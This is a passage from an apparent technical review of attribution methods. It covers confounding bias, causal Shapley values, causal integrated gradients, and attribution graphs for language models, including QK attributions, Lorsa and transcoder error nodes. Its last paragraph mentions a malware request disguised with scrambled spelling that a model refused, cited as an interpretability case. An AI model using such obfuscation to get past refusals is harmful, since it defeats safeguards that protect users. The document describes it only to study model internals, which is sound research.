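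A flexible network can infer a lot from an image, so the bias can be large. Pfeuffer and colleagues give the example of predicting alcohol misuse from brain scans. If misuse is more common among men for social reasons, a network that can infer sex from a scan will assign a higher risk to any male-looking brain, even one with no changes related to the disorder.

More data does not remove the bias. In a simulation, the team generated images with three patches. The brightness of the first depended partly on the covariate but had no effect on the outcome. The second also depended on the covariate and affected the outcome, while the third affected the outcome independently. They trained 50 networks at each sample size, up to 25,600 images. Without the covariate, the estimates became less variable as the sample grew, but the bias remained, and it was larger when the covariate had a stronger effect.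 This is because more data brings a network closer to g*, which includes the bias. The theorem also implies that the network will use the first patch, because its brightness helps to reveal the covariate, so an attribution that credits this patch would be faithful to the network.

The proposed remedy is to include the covariate as a control variable, but only in the last layer. The procedure has four steps:

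1. Train the network without the covariate on one part of the data.
2. Keep everything except the last layer, and treat the numbers that enter the last layer as features.
3. On the other part of the data, fit a regression of the outcome on these features and the covariate together, with a penalty on large feature coefficients.
4. Swap the parts, repeat, and average the results.

Giving the network the covariate as an input is less reliable than the control-variable method. A large network can reproduce the covariate's effect from the images it was trained on, so the training data do not determine how much of the effect to attribute to the covariate and how much to the images. The team tested this on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health database, resampling the training data so that age was strongly associated with high alcohol consumption. The test data did not have this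 association. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A network trained on balanced data scored 0.702, and one trained on the confounded data scored 0.614. Adding age as an input gave 0.612. The control-variable method scored 0.686 with three-way data splitting, but only 0.635 when both stages used the same data.

The method requires a recorded covariate whose effect adds to the effect of the image without interacting with it. The network's features must be rich enough to express the true image effect, and the regression must be able to represent the covariate's effect. When the team controlled linearly for an effect shaped like a sine wave, the bias in the image effect grew with more data, because the network became better at inferring the part that the linear control missed. Controlling for a noisy measurement of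 the covariate removes only part of the bias, however large the sample.

Finally, the image must not reveal the covariate completely. If ρ is the highest correlation between any function of the image and any function of the covariate, the squared error in the image effect can be up to 1/(1 − ρ²) times the model's avoidable prediction error. At ρ = 0.9 this factor is about 5.3, and at ρ = 1 there is no limit, because nothing in the data separates the two effects.

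A common alternative is to remove the correlation between a model's predictions and the covariate after training. This can leave the bias in place. In the lending example, we can write education as x = z + v, where z is family income, v is the part of education unrelated to it, and each has a variance of 1. (Predicting z from x then gives the slope of 0.5 that we assumed.) The model predicts 3.5x, and subtracting the average prediction for each level of family income leaves 3.5v. These adjusted predictions are uncorrelated with family income but still overstate the effect of education, since the correct remainder is 2v.

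### Bounding the bias when the variable cannot be measured

If nobody can measure the missing variable, we can still ask how strong it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derive a bound for this purpose. Let θ be the effect of interest when the analysis includes the missing variable, and θₛ the effect when it does not. In a model where the effect of interest is linear,

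$$|\theta - \theta_s| \le |\rho|\,\sqrt{R_Y^2\,\frac{R_D^2}{1 - R_D^2}}\;S.$$

R²_Y is the share of the unexplained variation in the outcome that the missing variable would explain, and R²_D is the corresponding share for the cause of interest. The scale S is the square root of the ratio of the outcome's unexplained variance to the cause's, which the analyst can estimate from the data. ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two parts of the analysis (not the same as Pfeuffer and colleagues' ρ). Its absolute value is at most 1, so a cautious analyst can set it to 1.

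In the lending example, education has a variance of 2, and the regression without family income leaves a variance of 4.5 in the score, so S = √(4.5/2) = 1.5. Family income would explain all of the remaining variation in the score and half of the variation in education. The bound is therefore √(1 × 0.5/0.5) × 1.5 = 1.5, which equals the bias. An analyst who made these assumptions would report a range of 2 to 5 for the slope, with the true value of 2 at its lower end. If the analyst had assumed that the missing variable explains at most 20% of the variation in education, the range would be 2.75 to 4.25, which excludes the true value. The bound depends on assumptions about the missing variable, and the analyst has to get those from another source.

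Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the method to 401(k) plans, tax-advantaged retirement accounts offered by American employers. In a 1991 survey, people eligible for a plan had $19,559 more in net financial assets than people who were not. Adjusting for income, age and other recorded characteristics reduced the estimated effect of eligibility to about $9,000. However, employer characteristics were missing from the data, and firms that offer a plan may also match their workers' contributions.

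The paper reports a *robustness value* of 5.4%, which means that a missing variable that explains less than 5.4% of the remaining variation in both eligibility and assets cannot bring the lower confidence limit down to zero. The team judged that employer characteristics might explain about 3% of the variation in eligibility and 4% of the variation in assets. Omitting them could then produce a bias of up to $4,196, but the lower confidence limit would still be $2,497.

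The paper extends the formula to nonlinear models, where it bounds only an average effect over a population. The attribution for a single applicant could be wrong by more than the average.

### Shapley values when one input causes another

Suppose now that the lender's model receives both inputs and computes 2x + 3z, and the explanation includes both. The explanation can still omit the causal link from family income to education. For our applicant, x = 4, z = 2 and v = 2, and the output is 14. Shapley values average over the orders in which inputs become known, so they depend on what the method assumes about the inputs not yet known.

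*Interventional* Shapley values draw unknown inputs from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. Knowing only education gives 2 × 4 = 8, and knowing only family income gives 3 × 2 = 6. The order in which the inputs become known makes no difference, so these are also the attributions. Each input receives credit for its direct effect on the model's output.

*Conditional* Shapley values fill in unknown inputs with values typical given the known ones. People with x = 4 have an average z of 2, so education alone already gives 14. People with z = 2 have an average x of 2, so family income alone gives 10. Education therefore contributes 14 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of 9. Family income contributes 10 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of 5. Correlation shifts credit from family income to education, much as it shifted credit in the earlier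 model that ignored one of its inputs.

*Causal* Shapley values account for the direction of causation, which here runs from family income to education. Setting family income to 2 raises average education to 2, which gives an output of 10. Setting education to 4 leaves family income at its average of zero, which gives an output of 8. Averaging over both orders of setting the inputs assigns 8 to family income and 6 to education.

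*Asymmetric* Shapley values use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Family income therefore comes first and receives 10, and education receives the remaining 4. The method gives up the axiom that interchangeable inputs receive equal shares, because it treats a cause differently from its effect.

| Shapley variant | Education (x) | Family income (z) | Credit to z for its effect through x |
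|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 8 | 6 | None |
| Conditional | 9 | 5 | Not separated from correlation |
| Causal | 6 | 8 | Half |
| Asymmetric | 4 | 10 | All |

Every row sums to 14. The names can be confusing because both methods involve interventions. Interventional Shapley values are computed by changing the model's inputs one at a time, as if someone had edited the application form. Causal Shapley values are computed by intervening on the process that produced the inputs, so changing one input also changes the inputs it affects.

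Researchers disagree about whether attributions should account for such dependencies, and I don't expect one answer to serve every purpose. If a regulator asks whether a lender's model uses family income, interventional values are the better choice. For a model that computes 2x and ignores family income, they give family income zero, while causal values give it 2 and asymmetric values give it 4. But those nonzero scores would be useful to someone who wants to know how family background affects lending decisions, because it affects them through education.

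### Integrated gradients along a causal graph

The number of calculations needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts integrated gradients, which requires less computation, to include causal links. The adapted method keeps the straight line from the baseline but divides each input's movement into a part its causes explain and a part they do not.

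The user supplies a causal graph of the inputs, which must not contain cycles. For each input with causes, the method then trains a small model s that predicts the input from those causes. At each of a series of points along the line, it calculates three things: the slope of the main model with respect to every input, the slope of every small model with respect to each cause, and the residual h, the part of each input that its causes do not predict. The attribution to input i is

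$$R_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dh_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \;+\; \sum_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

where α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The first term is the direct effect. The second adds the effects through every input j that i causes.

For our applicant, the small model predicts x = z. Education moves from 0 to 4, but family income explains 2 of this, so the residual moves from 0 to 2 and education receives 2 × 2 = 4. Family income receives 3 × 2 = 6 directly and 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 through education, for a total of 10. In this linear example, these attributions match the asymmetric Shapley values.

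The formula follows causal links for only one step. If a determines b, b determines c, and the model uses only c, the one-step version attributes the whole output to b and nothing to a, even though the graph contains both links. The attributions still add up exactly. Michiels and colleagues also give a two-step version, which attributes the output to a, and a general formula for longer chains.

The method was tested on simulated data with 100 to 1,000 inputs, where the true causal effect of changing each input could be calculated. For inputs without causes of their own, its rankings agreed almost perfectly with the true effects. Causal Shapley values came close but took much longer to compute, while conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients did considerably worse. The method should look best on these inputs because it concentrates credit on them, but its rankings also agreed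 with the true effects more closely than those of the other methods over all inputs.

These results assume that the graph is correct. In simulated gene data, Michiels and colleagues scored how well the method recovered the genes that drive the simulation, with 0 for a random ranking and 100 for a perfect one. With the correct graph, it scored 97.8. Removing 75% of the links among the driving genes reduced the score to 70.4, and reversing 75% of them reduced it to 50.7. Adding false links had little effect, and the score was still 93.9 at the highest level tested. The team suggests that the small models learn to give a false link almost no weight but cannot recover a link missing from the graph. Including a doubtful link therefore seems safer than leaving it out, provided that its direction is right.

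### What happens when a parent disappears from the graph

In a separate test, Michiels and colleagues deleted a parent (a direct cause) of selected inputs. Some of these inputs were linear functions of their parents. Others also had an interaction term, so the effect of one parent depended on the value of the other. For each selected input, they calculated the indirect effect with both the true mechanism and the learned small model, and treated the difference as the error.

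In the table, "inputs tested" is the number of selected inputs. "Median relative error" is the typical size of the error as a share of the true indirect effect, and the next column gives the share of inputs whose relative error exceeded 50%. "Correlation with product" is the average strength of the correlation between the error and the product of the two parents' values. A high value means the error varies with the interaction between the parents.

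| Graph | Mechanism | Inputs tested | Median relative error | Error above 50% | Correlation with product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents present | Interacting | 31 | 0.286 | 6.5% | 0.574 |
| Both parents present | Linear | 33 | 0.288 | 0.0% | 0.086 |
| One parent deleted | Interacting | 42 | 0.739 | 69.0% | 0.264 |
| One parent deleted | Linear | 48 | 0.789 | 81.3% | 0.085 |

Median errors were more than two and a half times as large when a parent was deleted, for both mechanisms. The comparison is approximate because the team selected the inputs separately for each setting. The interaction did not make the errors larger. With both parents present, the typical error was nearly the same for the two mechanisms, and after deletion it was slightly higher for the linear one. The interaction did change the pattern of the errors, which the product of the parents predicted much better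 than in the linear case. This is expected, because the small models add up a separate contribution from each parent and so cannot represent an interaction.

A more flexible small model could fix the errors caused by interactions, but not those caused by a missing parent. If the graph omits a cause of an input, that cause's influence becomes part of the input's residual, and the method counts it as the input's own direct effect. In the lending example, deleting the arrow from family income to education changes the attributions from 10 and 4 back to 6 and 8, the values that ordinary integrated gradients gives.

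## What is lost when attention patterns are held fixed, and can it be recovered?

Attribution graphs for language models, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in March 2025, omit causal links by design. They hold every attention pattern fixed at the values it took on the prompt, so a feature can supply the information that an attention head moves but cannot change where the head attends. This makes little difference on some prompts, but on others the part that needs explaining is why the head attends where it does, which the graph does not show.

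### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues start from one prompt and a trained cross-layer transcoder. The construction has six steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its activations, its attention patterns and the denominators in its normalization layers.
2. Replace the MLP layers with transcoder features.
3. At every layer and token position, add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. These differences become the error nodes.
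4. Treat the recorded attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants.
5. Compute the edges, working backwards from the output and from the active features.
6. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

Step 4 is a small change to the software. The code for *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, detaches the attention patterns and denominators so that no gradient flows into them, but leaves each head's OV matrix attached so that information can still pass through the head.

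The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own activation function, which returns zero unless its input, the *pre-activation*, exceeds a threshold. The pre-activation is therefore a linear function of the earlier nodes, and the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Here a_s is the source's activation and w is the *virtual weight*, the amount by which the target's pre-activation rises when the source's activation rises by 1. To find it, one adds up all the linear paths between the two features. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head. Leaving aside the constant rescaling from normalization,

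$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\text{paths } p} e_t^{\top}\Bigl(\prod_{h \in p} \alpha_h\,W_O^h W_V^h\Bigr)\,d_s,$$

where d_s is the source's decoder vector, e_t is the target's encoder vector, and α_h is the weight with which head h attends along the path. A cross-layer feature has a sum of this kind for every layer it writes to.

Since everything is linear, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation:

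$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds such graphs for a vision-language model and calls the result "a complete additive explanation" of how earlier representations influence later ones. This is additive completeness for every feature in the graph. The formula treats the attention weights as constants, so the sum is exact even though the QK circuit is missing.

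An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a feature promoting the word "Sally" has three incoming edges at the last token of a prompt. The first comes from a "Sally" feature at an earlier token, where its activation is 5, through a head that attends to that token with a weight of 0.8. The connection through the head's OV circuit has a strength of 1.5, so the virtual weight is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and the edge is 5 × 1.2 = 6. Another feature at the last token contributes 1, and an error node contributes 0.5. The edges sum to 7.5, the correct pre-activation.

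Suppose the head attends to "Sally" only because the word before it matches the last word of the prompt. If we change that earlier word, the attention weight falls to 0.1 and the first edge falls to 0.75. Ignoring anything else the head might then attend to, the pre-activation falls from 7.5 to 2.25, but the graph has no edge that represents this effect.

### Two prompts that the graphs failed to explain

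Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not central to the computation. They also found many prompts for which the missing attention circuits made their graphs essentially useless, and described two.

The first prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from features on the token "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" and to the output. It therefore shows that the model produced the name because it occurred earlier, but not why the model copied this word instead of "visiting" or "sad".

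Researchers had already found a mechanism for this kind of copying in much smaller models. One head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Sally" also records that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a later head, called an *induction head*, uses that record to attend to "Sally" and copies the name. The matching takes place in the QK circuit, and older methods could explain it in a two-layer model, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graphs are something of a step backward in this case.

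The second prompt is a multiple-choice question asking what year World War II ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answers "B". The graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", and to the token "B" itself. It does not show how the model chose 1945.

The team searched manually and found three features that respond to the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial. The team suspected that the model marks 1945 as correct, attends from the end of the prompt to the marked tokens, and copies a letter it had stored there earlier. But the model might instead label "B" and "1945" as belonging together and use the label to attend directly to "B". The graph could not distinguish between these explanations because they differ in how the model decides where to attend.

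### The same choice for input tokens

Methods that attribute to input tokens also have to either freeze the attention pattern, as CP-LRP (Ali and colleagues' version of layer-wise relevance propagation) does, or pass credit through it, as AttnLRP does. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, CP-LRP would assign the induction head's credit to the position of "Sally" and give none to the match that made the head attend there. AttnLRP can also credit the two occurrences of "Aunt" for that match.

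AttnLRP includes a real pathway through the softmax that CP-LRP leaves out, but this has not made it consistently more accurate. You et al. compared LRP scores with the effects of removing inputs and found that skipping the softmax improved the agreement, particularly in middle and late layers. Jantsch et al., by contrast, got the best rankings of input tokens when only part of the credit went through the values. The softmax pathway may matter but be hard to measure because of saturation and the implicit bias.

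*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a propagation rule and instead learns a ranking of a model's components by training. Each training step keeps roughly the k highest-ranked components, for a random k, shifts the others towards the values they would have on a different prompt, and adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer. The rest of the network, including its attention patterns, responds to each shift, so the ranking accounts for effects through the QK circuit.

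On a benchmark for locating circuits, this method significantly outperformed every baseline that Arora and colleagues tested, including AttnLRP. However, it needs training on a set of prompts for each task, and it produces a ranking, so we can't tell from an induction head's high rank which features the head matched.

### How to decompose an attention score

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., July 2025) added much of the missing information to attribution graphs. Its method relies on an attention score, before the softmax, being linear in the residual stream at the query position and also linear in the residual stream at the key position.

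A sparse autoencoder splits each of these vectors into features, a bias b and a reconstruction error ε:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i f_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j f_j + b + \varepsilon_k.$$

The score is x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying out gives

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i a'_j\, f_i^{\top} W_{QK} f_j \;+\; \sum_i a_i f_i^{\top} W_{QK}(b+\varepsilon_k) \;+\; \sum_j a'_j\,(b+\varepsilon_q)^{\top} W_{QK} f_j \;+\; (b+\varepsilon_q)^{\top} W_{QK}(b+\varepsilon_k).$$

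Each term in the first sum is the contribution of one query feature paired with one key feature. The other terms involve a bias or an error on at least one side. All the terms add up exactly to the score, and Kamath and colleagues call them *QK attributions*.

A drawback is the number of feature pairs, which reaches 10,000 for one head and one pair of tokens when 100 features are active at each position. The researchers therefore sort the terms by size and read the largest. In models that encode position by rotating the queries and keys, the score also depends on positional information that is not in the residual stream, so the formula needs an adjustment. Kamath and colleagues ignored positional effects when they interpreted the induction example, although they expect a model to prefer the most recent match.

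### Which heads carried an edge

QK attributions explain one head at a time, and a large model has many heads. To find the relevant ones, Kamath and colleagues calculate *head loadings*, which measure how much each head contributed to an edge.

Separating the contributions of individual paths to an edge is difficult in a graph built from transcoders, because an edge can span many layers and each path can pass through a different sequence of heads. With 12 heads per layer, a path has 13 options at each layer (one of the heads, or the residual stream). Over 10 layers this gives 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion sequences, without counting the different tokens a path might visit. A backward pass computes the sum over all these paths efficiently, but not their separate contributions.

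The solution is to place features after every layer, so that no edge can pass through more than one head in a row. Kamath and colleagues call this *checkpointing*. An edge between features in adjacent layers then has three parts: one through attention, one through the MLP and one through the residual stream. The part through attention is

$$\sum_{h} a_s a_t\,\bigl(v_t^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h v_s\bigr)\,\alpha_h(p_s, p_t),$$

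where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their vectors, and α_h is the weight with which head h attends from the target's position p_t to the source's position p_s. Each term is the loading of one head.

The team considered three ways to obtain the checkpoints. Two replace or decompose the output of each attention layer, but their errors accumulated in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the attributions. The team therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. With this method, attributions through the MLP layers are no longer linear, although linearity was the original reason for using transcoders. The attributions now depend on gradients at one prompt, so they may be hard to interpret or may hold only for that prompt.

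### Interventions on the query and key sides

The expanded graphs gave the researchers specific claims to test. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graphs indicated that a small set of heads carried the name to the end of the prompt. The QK attributions suggested that these heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles.

Kamath and colleagues then removed a "name of aunt/uncle" feature at the "Sally" token, but only from the input to the keys of heads with high loadings. They left the values unchanged, so the heads could still have copied the same information. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence for the pathway that the original graph omitted, because the intervention acted on that pathway alone.

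The effect required steering roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. The team suspects that when some heads stop attending to the name, later heads compensate. When the team froze the attention patterns of the unsteered heads, steering fewer than half as many heads produced the same effect.

An attention score may also depend on several matches at once. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", "Mary" features at the end of the prompt match "token after Mary" features on "Sue". Separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. An explanation that includes only the largest pair would miss the other reason for attending to "Sue".

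For the World War II question, the QK attributions supported the idea that the model marks the correct answer. The heads that fetch the answer generally tend to attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers reduced this feature on option B's tokens, and in some runs also added it to the tokens of option A or C. The model's answer changed, which they regard as validating the mechanism.

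In the banana example, the model is asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It says "Yes", but if "red" replaces "yellow" it says "No". The team found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the stated colour, as one might expect. In both prompts, the features behind the answer received strong inputs from fairly similar features on the word "banana", and nothing about these inputs explained the different answers.

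The difference was in which heads carried the information. *Concordance heads* attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and *discordance heads* attend to it when the colour does not fit. Together, the "yellow" and "banana" features raise the attention scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" have the opposite effect.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues used the prompt with "yellow" and changed only the query side of these heads, reducing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended more. Moderate changes were enough to switch the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance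 heads.

The same heads appeared to check arithmetic. For the statement 18 + 5 = 23, they responded to a match between the number 5 and a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5. Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first computed the sum. Without the attention scores, it would have been hard to rule out the plausible but wrong account that the model computes the answer and then compares it with the one given.

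### What the decomposed scores still miss

The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head's attention weights depend on the differences between scores, but QK attributions explain each score separately. In the following invented example, a head divides its attention between two positions, and two feature pairs account for the entire score at each.

| Contribution to the score | First position | Second position |
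|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Pair 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 |

The attention weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. Pair 1 contributes the most at both positions, so it would be at the top of both lists. But removing it leaves scores of 1 and −1 and the same weights, whereas removing pair 2 makes the weights equal. Comparing the lists shows this, and Kamath and colleagues compute attributions, including negative ones, for all positions. However, they had no automatic way to find the comparisons that matter.

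This was still a problem in May 2026, when *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presented an interactive tool for studying attention heads. Luger and colleagues note that a head could attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise, just by giving the first a higher score. They had examined one pair of tokens at a time, so they would have missed this kind of logic.

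Reconstruction errors also limit how far back one can trace an attention pattern. For the World War II question, Kamath and colleagues wanted to know how the model determines that 1945 is correct. The graph pointed to features for 1945 as the end of the war and to features on the words of the question, but error nodes obscured the connections between these tokens. There is therefore better evidence for how the model finds the marked answer than for how it marks that answer as correct.

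Explaining what an attention head does on one prompt does not explain what it does in general. Luger and colleagues studied the head that selects multiple-choice answers and found no multiple-choice questions in the text on which it was most active. The head also helped to classify sentiment and follow a dialogue, with different features involved each time. In each case, it seemed to copy content that the model had marked as relevant. The team's best guess is that this is a single general behaviour, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test.

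Another head attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its QK attributions made sense for individual years and suggested a rule covering 1000 to 1999. Testing every year showed that the head attends strongly only up to 1986, a limit that neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had revealed.

A third head, which tends to attend to the item that does not belong, shows what the attributions can add. The team wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities are in one country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other cities. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", for reasons nobody could have seen from the words alone. The QK attributions showed a match between Ivory Coast features on the query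 side and Zambian features on the key side, and an earlier head had written the Zambian features to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

### Replacing attention layers with simpler parts

Transcoders split an MLP layer into sparse features, and several groups have tried to do the same for attention layers. A single head may be the wrong unit for this decomposition because one head can have several unrelated behaviours, and several heads can share one behaviour, which researchers call *attention superposition*.

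*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes *multi-token transcoders*. Each feature reads from one token, moves information using a learned combination of the layer's existing attention patterns, and writes to another token. When the team restricted each feature to one head, they needed about two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, which they take as moderate evidence for attention superposition. The method shows what information moves and between which tokens, but it cannot explain why the information moves between those tokens, because it takes the attention patterns from the original model.

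Jermyn and colleagues also tried to model attention patterns, using query and key features that interact only in matched pairs. In the simplest version, each feature was a single direction. They struggled to bring the normalized error below about 0.25 without using too many features, and around a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the fit. Perhaps a reasonable number of such simple pairs cannot reproduce how attention patterns form, although they could not rule out a training problem.

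He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, avoid this restriction on the QK side. Their replacement layer, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), has thousands of small heads, of which only a few are active on each token. Each head reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back, so its activation at position i is a single number:

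$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,v_j.$$

This number splits exactly into contributions from the current and earlier tokens. Lorsa learns the QK circuit that produces the attention weights A, and a group of heads shares that circuit. A researcher can apply QK attribution to a feature that the original model spreads over several heads, because the feature can have a single QK circuit in Lorsa. For example, one Lorsa head predicts "you" by induction, a behaviour that two heads in the original model share almost equally.

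Lorsa heads can respond to specific properties of the input. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads in Llama-3.1-8B's replacement layers read the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 meets all three conditions. In an automated test on the smaller model Pythia-160M, He and colleagues compared the interpretability of Lorsa heads and sparse autoencoder features in 24 settings. Lorsa scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

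For Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa replaces the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000, of which 128 are active per token, and uses 512 million parameters per layer instead of 64 million. Many of these parameters end up unused. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that initializing Lorsa with the directions that the original heads use, along with their query and key weights, sharply reduces this waste and improves the reconstruction.

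A more basic concern is that Lorsa is trained to match the attention layer's output. He and colleagues show that the learned QK circuits are not just copies of the original ones, so Lorsa could produce a similar output while attending for different reasons than the original model. Explaining a Lorsa head's attention is then not the same as explaining the model's. Luger and colleagues object instead that general behaviours such as induction may need many output directions, so Lorsa splits them into many narrow heads whose QK circuits are still complicated.

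OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group that developed Lorsa, combines it with MLP transcoders in *complete replacement models*. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the interpretability website Neuronpedia could generate attribution graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that these graphs have separate nodes for Lorsa heads. For each head, a panel lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs.

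These graphs therefore include both the information that moved and a reason it moved. But replacing the attention layers adds reconstruction error to the error already introduced by the MLP transcoders. Kamath and colleagues rejected two other ways of decomposing attention outputs because errors accumulated, so the share of error nodes is worth checking here too.

### Simplifying the original attention scores

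Other methods keep the model's own attention layers and try to reduce the number of terms in each score. With query-key transcoders, researchers train one sparse dictionary for the queries and another for the keys, then learn a mask that shortens the list of QK attributions by removing feature pairs that aren't needed for the attention pattern. Training the mask can take a lot of compute, because two dictionaries of 10,000 features each would have 100 million pairs for every head.

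ACC++ extends attention-causal communication (ACC). It relies on the fact that heads communicate through low-dimensional subspaces, which one can find by analysing a head's QK matrix. When a head attends to a token, ACC looks for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components had not written to that subspace. ACC replaces the softmax with a linear measure of how much higher the head scores one token than the average of the others.

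This measure accounts for competition between positions. In the example with two positions, the preference for the first position is 5 − 3 = 2. Pair 1 contributes 4 − 4 = 0 to it, and pair 2 contributes 1 − (−1) = 2, so the ranking of the pairs now reflects what determines the attention weights. With many positions, though, the average can hide a single strong competitor.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) uses a contrastive method to find small subspaces of the joint query-key space in which matching queries and keys produce high scores. In large language models, the method found subspaces for semantic categories and for *binding*, which keeps track of which items belong together. In the multiple-choice example, one hypothesis was that the model links "B" to "1945" through binding. These subspaces can describe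 a head's behaviour across many prompts, but they cover only the distinctions that the researchers contrast.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) change the model instead of the analysis. They continue training an existing model with a gate on every connection between two tokens in each attention head. A gate opens with probability σ(q_i · k_j), where σ converts the match between query and key into a number from 0 to 1. If the gate is closed, no information moves between the two tokens through that head. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) below a chosen limit.

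The resulting models kept only 0.22% of the connections in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. GPT-2's target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 originally, and OLMo's was 2.29, compared with 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, and OLMo largely kept its performance on a range of benchmarks. To account for at least 90% of a model's preference for the correct answer, Draye and colleagues needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between components.

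Sparse attention also simplifies attribution graphs, because fewer heads contribute to each edge and there are fewer attention scores to explain. Explaining the remaining scores still requires QK attributions or something similar. The graphs also describe the retrained model rather than the original. The retrained model's loss is nearly unchanged, so it predicts text about as well as the original, but the extra training encouraged it to move information in simpler ways that the original may not use.

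## What do error nodes, pruning and inactive features hide?

Attribution graphs also lose information in the MLP layers, where error nodes represent whatever the transcoder features miss. Pruning then removes most of the other nodes to make the graph readable. The completeness and replacement scores measure both losses, but they cannot show when a feature matters because it was inactive, or when a researcher has mislabelled a feature.

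### Why tracing stops at an error node

A transcoder must approximate each MLP output with few active features, so its training trades accuracy against sparsity. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Part of the error arises because even these dictionaries are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might represent.

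Enlarging the dictionary reduces the error slowly. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained transcoders of several sizes for the language model Qwen3-8B-Base. Each doubling of the number of features cut the unexplained share of the variance by about 11% of its previous value. If that trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features. The error also varied by layer. With the same number of active features in every layer, the unexplained share was over 40% in layers 15–19 and under 4% in the last of the 36 layers.

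Adding the errors back makes the output match the original model's, however poor the reconstruction is. If an MLP's true output is (2, 1) and the transcoder returns (1.8, 0.7), the error node holds (0.2, 0.3), and the later layers still receive (2, 1). The output would match even if the transcoder always returned zero, because the error node would then hold the entire MLP output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that the errors are specific to one input, so the match holds only for that input.

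The error has causes in the model, since the MLP and the transcoder both compute their outputs from the same residual stream, but the graph stores only the error's value, not what produced it. An error node may therefore show that something unexplained contributed 0.5 to a feature, but not what it represented or where it came from. Ameisen and colleagues call this unobserved part of the mechanism "dark matter".

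In one example, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware and disguises the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph shows the features behind the refusal but not what activated them. The transcoder would do better on more typical text.

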